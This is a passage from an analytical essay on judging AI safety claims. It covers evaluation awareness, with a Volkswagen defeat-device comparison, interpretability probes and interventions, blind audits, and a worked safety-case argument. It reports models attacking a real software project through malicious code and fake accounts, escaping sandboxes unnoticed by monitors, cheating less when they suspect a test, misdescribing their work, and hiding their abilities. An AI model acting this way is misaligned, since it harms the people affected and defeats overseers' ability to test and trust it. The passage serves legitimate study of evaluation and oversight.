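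The rule had a recognisable form, so Contag and colleagues could write a program to search for it. They examined about 900 versions of engine software and found a possible defeat device (the regulators' term for such a mechanism) in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years. They also found a simpler device in a Fiat Chrysler car, which cleaned its exhaust less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, longer than the European laboratory test, which took just under 20 minutes.

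### When a trained model recognises a test

An AI developer could copy Volkswagen's method by adding a rule to the scaffold that recognises an evaluator's account and sends its questions to a more cautious model. An auditor who can read the scaffold's code could find this rule, much as Contag and colleagues found the curves.

A model can also recognise or suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This comes from patterns the model learned in training rather than from a written rule, so there is no line of code to look for, and nobody at the company need have intended it. It can also extend to new tests. Volkswagen's rule depended on a few known schedules and failed as soon as researchers drove on ordinary roads, but a language model might respond to an implausible company name or a password left somewhere suspiciously convenient.

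Volkswagen's software always changed the car's behaviour when it detected a test, but a model may suspect a test and carry on as before. A reviewer therefore has to find out both how often the model suspects a test and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this to psychology experiments, where people also behave differently when they know the test conditions. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien writes that a model could mislead an evaluator by hiding what it can do or by appearing more cooperative than it is.

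A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in real use. If it thinks it is in a simulation, it may take a harmful action because it assumes that nobody will get hurt.

### Replaying a real incident

An accident in July 2026 gave evaluators a rare chance to compare behaviour in a simulation with behaviour that affected real people. UK AISI gave several models a hacking challenge with internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it treated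 the maintainer as a simulated character.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI with simulated tools. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on in the long task, just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even when it acknowledged, in answer to a separate question, that this would harm a real person. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A model's answers to questions about what is acceptable are therefore weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a task.

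Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | What affects the reading of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated |
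| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Stated in 24% of runs that its tool results were fabricated |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Mostly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back |

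Mythos 5's 60% rate is strong evidence of a problem, especially because the model had done the same kind of thing to a real person. The two clean results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller, and Opus 5.5 might attack if it did not suspect a test. The tests could also have missed a low attack rate. A rate of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 implies at least about 300 runs, and a clean result from 300 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 1%, or higher if runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike.

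XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models did better. The candidate explanations are better training and greater awareness of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to training. The comparison can therefore justify more confidence that Mythos 5 was unsafe in this setting than that its successors are safe.

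### Fewer sandbox violations, more suspicion

The same question applies to Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. The company reported fewer sandbox escapes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

The model may be less inclined to break out, or it may have recognised the tests more often and held back. To tell these apart, an evaluator would need to know how much the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test.

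cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the company for leaving this out. Anthropic's own audit, which drew on readings of the model's internal activity, linked awareness of a test to a specific choice or action in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

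A small experiment by a blogger suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and in some runs added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse) cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%.

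An evaluator who saw only the runs with the extra line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. The rate in real use could be higher than 34%, because the model may have suspected a test even without the line. But peralice describes the work as very tentative, and one artificial task is weak evidence of how large the effect is elsewhere.

Fable 5.2's results on a separate benchmark, which peralice was still helping to develop, show why scoring needs care. At first, peralice assumed that the automatic graders had flagged some runs by mistake, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions.

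### What a 96% rate of suspicion does to a clean result

In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

If a reviewer had 300 clean runs from such a test and relied only on those in which the model never raised the possibility, she would have 12 left, and her upper bound would rise from 1% to about 22%.

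This calculation may be too harsh, because a model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily believe it or act on it. Or it may be too generous, because the model could have recognised the test in the other 12 runs without saying so in writing. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

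A failed test keeps most of its value as evidence even if the model suspected it was being watched, because there is little reason to expect better behaviour when it doesn't. The main exception is a model that misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating even those failures as important evidence, since some models have also believed they were in a simulation during real use.

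### Better tests and their limits

Evaluators can make tests more realistic by building them from records of actual work and removing details that look artificial. This gets harder as models improve. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the first part of their replay because it suspected a simulation too often for the results to be trustworthy. Realistic tests can also cause harm outside the test. AISI's July test was realistic partly because the models had internet access, which Mythos 5 used to attack a real project. Simulated tools prevent such harm, but they also give the model clues that it is being tested.

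Records of real use can avoid the problem of staging, but reviewers may not have all the relevant records or may miss a failure in them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

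The rate also depends on which records are searched. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The smaller rate is not necessarily more reassuring, because the wider search included a great many transcripts where the models had no opportunity to break into anything.

Reviewers also cannot assume that automatic monitors will notice every failure. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a monitor checked Mythos 5.2's actions but not its reasoning. The model refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. Earlier models had succeeded in less than 15% of their attempts. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are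 weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Outside testers can look for differences that a developer has missed or would prefer not to find, as the researchers in West Virginia did. An insurer could test the forecasting model in a similar way by mixing paired questions about cancelled contracts into its staff's ordinary queries. The questions would come from the usual accounts and be written in the usual style, so the model and the company would be unlikely to treat them differently. The insurer would need to repeat the test after each update, and it could test only situations that its staff could plausibly be in.

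A model can recognise a test even when an independent organisation runs it. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined early versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. According to an online review, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo found so much evaluation awareness that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

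Evaluators can also measure the effect of awareness by adding or removing signs of a test, as peralice did. If the model behaves the same way in both versions, its suspicions matter less, and if it doesn't, evaluators can allow for the difference. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to include safety margins for the limitations of their assessments. For a fivefold effect, a crude margin would raise the bound set by 300 clean trials from 1% to 5%. But evaluators can only compare more suspicion with less, because they can't guarantee that the model suspects nothing in either version.

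### What behaviour can reveal about new conditions

Even perfect tests under present conditions may not show what a system would do under different ones. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI used on new patients taking a drug that holds their blood pressure constant. They derive bounds on what an observer can predict in such cases, assuming the AI bases its choices on an internal model of the world. The bounds apply even if the observer knows which outcome the AI is trying to achieve.

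A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Score each patient's outcome from 0 to 1. Among the present patients who receive a given treatment, let q be the share whose blood pressure already happens to be at the level that the drug will maintain, and let m be their average outcome. For the remaining share, 1 − q, nobody has seen what would happen at that blood pressure. The AI might believe anything from the worst outcome to the best. The average outcome that it expects for the new patients therefore lies between

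q × m and q × m + (1 − q)

Suppose m is 0.9 for treatment A and 0.5 for treatment B. If q is 0.9 for both, the AI expects between 0.81 and 0.91 from A and between 0.45 and 0.55 from B, so the observer can predict that it will choose A. If q is 0.4, the ranges are 0.36 to 0.96 for A and 0.20 to 0.80 for B. These overlap, so the AI could choose either. Observing more of the present patients would make the estimates of q and m more precise, but it would not narrow the ranges, because their width depends only on how often the new condition already occurs.

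When the observer does not know the AI's goal either, she has even more explanations to choose between. For the forecasting company, the difficult case is an insurer that starts cancelling policies automatically whenever a forecast falls below 30%. If staff have read every answer until now, q is zero for the new arrangement. If the model took its readers into account, its past behaviour would put no limit on what it might do under that arrangement. The reviewer would have to test the automatic arrangement itself, or look inside the model for signs that it represents how people will use its answers.

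## Looking for goals and plans inside the model

Nobody can test the forecasting model under every future arrangement, so a reviewer may want to examine how it produces its answers. She can't read the weights the way she reads scaffold code, but she can record the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes a question. Researchers call these numbers the model's internal activity, and they change with every question while the weights stay fixed. If the model slants its forecasts to keep customers, some part of that activity probably differs when a customer is about to leave, and changing that part of the activity should change the forecast.

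### How to inspect a model

To look for a goal or a plan, the reviewer would:

1. Get access to the weights, or to an interface that lets her record and change the internal activity.
2. Write down what the goal or plan would look like inside the model before she searches for it.
3. Train a probe, which is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the activity, and compare it with control probes.
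4. Carry out a causal intervention, which means changing the activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes as her hypothesis predicts.
5. Try the method on models whose goals are known, to learn how often it finds them and how often it raises a false alarm.

The forecasting company has the weights, but a company that builds on another developer's model usually has to ask that developer to inspect it.

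For the forecasting model, the hypothesis might be that the activity represents "this customer may cancel" and that this representation raises the stated chance of good news. Finding the representation alone would be unsurprising, because any competent model will represent a threat to cancel that is written in the question.

Probes need controls because a flexible probe can succeed by memorising its training examples, or by working out the answer itself from information the model never processed in that way. The reviewer can train the same probe on the text of the question alone, or on examples with shuffled labels. If it does about as well as it did on the model's activations, the original result isn't evidence about the model.

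Activation patching is a common form of intervention. The reviewer runs the model on two questions and copies the activity at one point from the second run into the first. For example, she could copy activity from a run in which the customer threatens to cancel into one in which the customer doesn't. If the forecast becomes more optimistic, the model uses the information about the threat. Another form of intervention, steering, adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the activity.

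### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe can find information in a model that has no influence on what the model does next, just as a car's dashboard clock has no influence on how the car drives. Even finding information about the model's future outputs doesn't prove that the model is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, although counting in twos takes no planning.

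Rhyming is a good test of planning because a poet has to think about the end of a line before reaching it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also inserted activity representing other words at the line break in 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the corresponding word.

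In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tried simpler methods on three families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the model's activity at the line break, on average eight tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote that word. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes trained on the start of the second line. On ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that used only how common each token was. The models had evidently gathered information at the line break about the coming rhyme.

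Patching showed that most of the models didn't use the rhyme information at the line break. Ma and Rui replaced the activity there with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, although the result varied a lot between the five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was close to zero. Those two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, and patching that word did change their rhymes. A reviewer with only the probe results would have thought that all three models were carrying out a plan from the line break.

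Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning. A representation inside the model must cause it to produce a particular later word and must also shape the words that lead up to it. In their simplest test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent the word "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 usually got this right. Models chose "an" less often when Hanna and Ameisen removed the activity representing the planned word. Amplifying that activity in cases where a model had failed greatly improved performance.

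In couplets, by contrast, Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to suit it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open-weight models, also using steering and rhymes. The two results can both be true, because models can do some planning without planning a whole line. A developer wanting to claim that its model "does not plan" could choose whichever definition of planning gives that answer, so it should commit to one before the inspection.

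### Plans inside game-playing networks

The strongest evidence of planning comes from games, where researchers know what a good plan would be. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned to play from rewards, without a built-in model of what its moves would do.

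Bush and colleagues guessed that for each square the network would represent whether it was going to push a box off that square, and in which direction, and that it would represent its own route in a similar way. Small probes could read both from the network's internal activity, and did far better than the same probes trained on the board itself. The researchers also made the network wait five moves before acting. During the wait, the plans they decoded became steadily more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still searching.

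The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route, so they added patterns from the probes to its activity to make it plan the long one. It walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random patterns. Making it push a box the long way worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

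This is strong evidence because the hypothesis correctly predicted a specific, unhelpful behaviour. It is also about the easiest case for such work, because the network is small and the board suggests what to look for and where. Nobody has a comparable diagram of how a forecaster might try to keep an insurer's business.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They switched off its external search program and examined the network alone, which picks a move after processing the position once. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network didn't.

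If Leela looks ahead, the square where it would land on the third move (its own second move, after the opponent's reply) should already affect its choice of first move. When Jenner and colleagues patched that square in one layer, the odds of the correct move fell by enough to lower a 50% probability to about 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square had a much smaller effect. They also found that one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers controlling how information flows between squares carried information from the third move back to the first. Setting it to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy.

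Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to require looking ahead, so they don't claim that Leela does this in every position. Even where it does look ahead, it may not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded the move that Leela favoured at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

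The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the later layers favoured safe play, and most of the winning moves involved sacrificing a piece. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safe play, it recovered the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. So a reviewer who finds a planning mechanism still has to test what the whole system does. She also can't infer from cautious behaviour that the model isn't computing a bolder plan internally.

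### GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues used both behavioural tests and internal inspection to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They had it move one step at a time towards a goal square on a grid written out as text. The model could see the whole grid, so it had no need to explore or remember. It made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

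The model's moves got worse as the task got harder. On open grids every move was on a shortest path, but in the mazes only about two thirds were. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model was probably responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in about two thirds of runs, compared with the half or so expected if it had no preference between the paths.

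Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. This is a small example of a model tending towards something nobody asked it to pursue. The researchers found this tendency through behavioural tests, without looking inside the model, which shows that such tests are useful.

To inspect the model, the researchers recorded its internal activity at the end of the prompt, just before it began its written reasoning. A probe took this activity and the coordinates of a square, and classified the square as the agent, the goal, a wall or empty. A non-linear probe reached up to 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% on the same grids for a linear probe, which can only add up weighted numbers. The non-linear probe's map was blurred, with several squares around the true goal labelled as the goal, but its top prediction was on average less than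 two steps from the true goal.

The large gap between the linear and non-linear probes is a reason to interpret the result cautiously. The model may store its map in a form that a linear probe can't read, as Arghal and colleagues think, or the non-linear probe may have computed part of the map itself. A reviewer would want to see how well the non-linear probe does on a copy of the model with random weights.

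Some of the model's mistakes may have been sensible moves given an inaccurate map. To test this, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the moves the model had made.

| Grid size | Moves that were right on the real grid | Moves that were right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
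| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the actual grid were correct on the map decoded from the model. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures came from the model's inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. If so, a tester who saw only the failures would underestimate how consistently the model pursued the goal.

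But the real grid still accounted for the model's moves better than the decoded map did, at every size. Some wrong moves would also look right on almost any bad map. If the goal is up and to the right on an open grid, moving up and moving right are both correct, and a map that misplaces the goal can easily make moving down or left correct. The 57.9% would be more informative if compared with the figure for maps with the goal placed at random.

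Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to read the model's next ten moves at once. After the model had finished reasoning, the best probe got the next move right 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The probes did much worse on longer sequences. At best, they got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, using activity recorded before the reasoning. Random guessing would get five right about once in a thousand attempts, but this baseline is easy to beat because routes through a grid often continue in a straight line.

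The intervention is the weakest part of the evidence. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was right on both. They copied activity from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other, in one of three layers and at one of four places in the text, including the places where the probes had worked. The model did not change its move in any of the 456 runs.

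Patching all the layers at once did change the move when they patched where the grid was written or immediately before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like showing it another grid, so this is little evidence of how the model chooses. As a control, they patched between grids with the same correct move, and the model's choice stayed the same in all 144 runs.

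A reviewer could conclude that GPT-OSS-20B pursues a given goal on simple grids, that keys distract it, and that its internal activity contains rough information about where things are and what it will do next. The study doesn't establish that the decoded map or plan guides the model's moves. It also doesn't show whether the model has goals of its own, because the prompt supplied the goal. For a safety case, the 17% figure is probably more useful than the 75.7% figure because it describes the model's behaviour.

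### A thousand small classifiers

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probing for goals can work at all. They criticise an earlier proposal to train a probe on many networks, some goal-directed and some not, so that it can classify new networks as one or the other. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points came from different places. They then used a second classifier to identify, from each network's weights, which task the network had learned.

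A linear classifier did no better than chance, and neither did a non-linear one. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights. The underlying idea, which philosophers call multiple realisability, is that quite different mechanisms can do the same job. For example, someone who had learned to recognise the spring in one of Dennett's alarm clocks would not find one in a battery-powered clock.

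The experiment is a reason not to expect one probe to recognise goals in every network, but it is weak evidence about the inspections described above. The classifiers were given only the raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues, like most researchers who use probes, read the activity of a running model. Raw weights are hard to compare because two networks can compute the same thing with different weights. A thousand examples may also have been too few, or the classifiers unsuitable, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly acknowledge.

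Sorting points is also a very minimal goal. These networks don't act over several steps or adjust to obstacles, so they may have nothing inside that resembles a plan. Bush and colleagues did find something resembling a plan in the Sokoban network, by studying that one network closely. A safety claim is also about one product, so a probe that works only on that product's model would be enough until the weights change.

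### Blind audits of models with planted behaviour

Nobody knows for certain what goals a commercial model has, so inspecting one can't show how reliable the inspection method is. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In a 2025 exercise run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it.

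A later exercise went worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors at the AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI examined five models, two of which concealed some of their abilities in tests. After up to 160 hours of combined work, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They missed one of the two that concealed abilities and wrongly flagged all three that did not. When they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

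Deception probes correctly flagged one model that was hiding its ability across many tasks, and Taylor and colleagues thought them more promising than reading transcripts. But the probes also reacted to odd habits that the opposing team had given some models, such as overusing double negatives. The scores are very rough because the exercise had only five models and one team of auditors. It tested for hidden ability rather than hidden goals, but harmless quirks could also set off a goal probe.

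Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, across 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and trained these versions not to confess. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

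The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, a second AI wrote many varied document openings, and the model under audit continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This required no access to the model's weights. Tools that read or changed internal activity were less effective. They helped somewhat on the easiest group of models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly reduced success on the models with the strongest training against confession.

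Some of the trouble came from using the tools. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool listed internal features clearly related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another tool steered models towards honesty, and they confessed to faults they didn't have. Success fell to 22.3% with this tool. An intervention can create the behaviour that a reviewer is looking for, which is a good reason to also try it on models that don't have that behaviour.

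All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure the rate of false alarms. It is also unclear how well the results apply to current models. Llama 3.3 is much less capable than they are, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than one that developed gradually. On the other hand, the auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by today's standards, and a better agent might find more with the same tools. Until somebody plants behaviours in a current model and runs blind audits on it, a developer has no good basis for quoting a success rate.

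### Why finding nothing proves little

The success rates from *AuditBench* give a rough idea of how much a clean inspection should reduce suspicion of a hidden goal. If a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and uses a method that finds hidden goals 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. On the hardest group of models in the benchmark, the average success rate was 22.2%, and at that rate a clean result would lower the chance only to about 8%.

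Researchers can miss a goal by searching in the wrong place. When Ma and Rui patched components of Gemma-3-27B one at a time at the line break, none had a measurable effect, but patching five together switched the rhyme 46% of the time. Someone who tested only single components would have reported that none of them mattered. The 456 failed patches in GPT-OSS-20B may have failed for a similar reason, because a model can often recover the original information from layers the researchers didn't patch.

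Inspection tools can also miss goals or plans that are there. The Anthropic researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model had improvised the other half or their method had missed the plan.

A system can also pursue a goal without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked their progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal. They also imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. A probe for "cheese" would find nothing in this mouse, because its goal depends partly on the fact that the yellow thing in its maze is cheese.

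The forecasting product could have a goal of this kind. Its scaffold might save a note that reads "this client prefers good news". The model would slant its answers whenever it read the note, but a reviewer who inspected the weights, or the model's activity without the note, would find no lasting aim of keeping that client. The reviewer has to inspect the model while it runs inside the full product, with its notes and tools.

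Volkswagen's investigators could search hundreds of firmware versions for a rule because they knew what it looked like. No one can yet describe the form every possible goal would take in a network, so a successful intervention is much more informative than a failed search. If inserting "may cancel" makes forecasts more optimistic and inserting "may cancel a holiday" doesn't, that is strong evidence against the company's claim, even if many other probes found nothing.

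### What an outsider can check without the weights

An outside reviewer can repeat most of this research, because it uses open-weight models and many of the researchers have published their code. She can learn this way whether a method works, but not what it would reveal about the forecasting company's model. She depends on the company for that, unless a regulator with the power to demand access can help her.

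She can still examine how the company did its inspection. She should ask for the hypothesis and the date it was written down, the control probes, and every intervention the team tried, including those that had no effect. A report that gives a probe's accuracy but no intervention results supports only a claim about what information the model contains. "We found no goal" means little without a list of the goals, layers and situations the team examined.

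She can also test the inspectors. She could take ten copies of an open-weight model, train some to favour customers who threaten to leave, give the others harmless quirks, and ask the company's team to identify which are which. If the team flags the harmless copies or misses the others, she has little reason to trust its report on the company's own model. A good score would be encouraging, though the company's model may be harder to interpret than the test copies.

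She could also write the probes and interventions herself and have the company run them. She would get the results without needing access to the weights. To make cheating harder, she could include tests whose results she already knows, such as whether inserting a different port's name changes which port the forecast is about. She would still need evidence that the company ran her code on the version it sells.

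Some useful tools need no access to the model's internals. The three that worked best for Sheshadri and colleagues only changed how the auditor prompted the model, for example by writing the first words of its reply. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow this, but a developer could let reviewers do it without giving them the weights. This would take the forecasting company little effort, and on the present evidence the reviewer might learn more from it than from a probe.

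## Combining the evidence in a safety case

Suppose the reviewer of the forecasting product has the company's documents, behavioural tests that revealed no problems, and an inspection report that found no hidden goal. Each supports a different part of the company's claim, and each has a weakness that the others may not make up for. To judge them together, she needs the whole argument laid out.

### An argument tree for the forecasting product

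The company claims that the forecasting system does not pursue goals across sessions in its stated use, in which an insurer's employees ask about ports and read the answers themselves. The system consists of version 3 of the model, its search tool and its scaffold. A session is one employee's question and any follow-ups, and the scaffold deletes the model's notes when the session ends.

This is consistent with the product pursuing an accurate answer within a session, as it does whenever it rewords a failed search. The company denies that answers in separate sessions work towards the same outside result, such as a renewed contract.

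Lee and colleagues include this kind of claim in their templates for AI safety cases. They call it "goal-limited" and class it as intrinsic because it depends on the model itself, unlike control-based claims, which depend on restrictions around the model. But their example is a system that cannot start tasks or alter parameters without a human instruction, and a scaffold could enforce that on a model with any goals.

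The forecasting claim can cause the same confusion. Deleting the notes stops the model from carrying a plan from one session to the next, but if its weights incline it to keep customers, it can still bias its answers towards that outcome in every session. The company therefore has to show both that nothing passes between sessions and that the weights contain no such inclination.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main defeater |
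|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model writes in one session reaches it in another | Scaffold code, permissions, and an auditor's attempts to pass a message between sessions | A later search may find text that the model left on a website |
| Training never rewarded effects on later sessions | Training objective, reward code, and the log of which versions the company kept | The model may have picked up the aim from human writing |
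| The model's answers do not favour a lasting outcome | Paired questions about contracts, asked in many fresh sessions | The model may have recognised the test |
| No internal representation of a lasting outcome steers the answers | Probes and causal interventions on the running product | The method may miss goals, and nobody knows how often |
| Customers use the service as stated | Access logs, contracts and interviews with insurers' staff | A customer may have connected software that acts on the answers |

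The safety case also needs to argue that these sub-claims together support the main claim. To pursue a goal across sessions, the system would have to carry the goal over from one session to the next or already have it in its weights. The scaffold evidence addresses the first possibility, and the training records, tests and inspection address the second. The evidence about customers shows whether the service they use resembles the one examined.

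A reviewer can challenge this step too, because an insurer's employee might paste last week's answers into this week's question and so restore the memory that the scaffold deletes. The company could reply by narrowing the stated use to questions that don't include earlier answers, or by testing what happens when users include them.

Some defeaters are easier to remove than others. Engineers can block the search tool from submitting text to websites, and an auditor can confirm the block. But no training record can rule out that the model learned an aim from human writing, so the behavioural tests and the inspection have to reduce that doubt. If some doubt remains, the company has to say how much and why it considers that acceptable.

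### What three clean results add up to

This example uses invented numbers to show how the evidence combines. The reviewer starts with a 20% chance that the claim is false, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). For each result, she then estimates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if the claim is false divided by its probability if the claim is true. A result with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the more the result supports the company's claim.

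She gives the documents 0.8, because a company whose model had acquired an unintended goal would probably hold much the same documents. She gives the behavioural tests 0.2, on the assumption that a model with a lasting goal would pass them one time in five and a model without one would always pass. The inspection gets 0.5, which would be right for a method that finds half of all such goals and never raises a false alarm. Multiplying gives

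0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02

Odds of 0.02 correspond to a probability of 0.02 / 1.02, or about 2%.

Now suppose there is an even chance that a model with a goal would recognise the questions as a test and answer them honestly. It would then pass for certain in half of the cases and one time in five in the other half, so the behavioural ratio becomes

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

With this ratio the odds are 0.06, and the chance that the claim is false is about 6%.

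Both calculations multiply the ratios, which is correct only if the results are independent of one another, both when the claim is true and when it is false. This is often wrong. Suppose the inspection team recorded the model's activity on the same test questions. When the model recognises a test, whatever would have slanted its answer may stay inactive, and the inspectors will find nothing either. The chance that a model with a goal passes both checks is then

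0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55

| Assumption | Combined ratio | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
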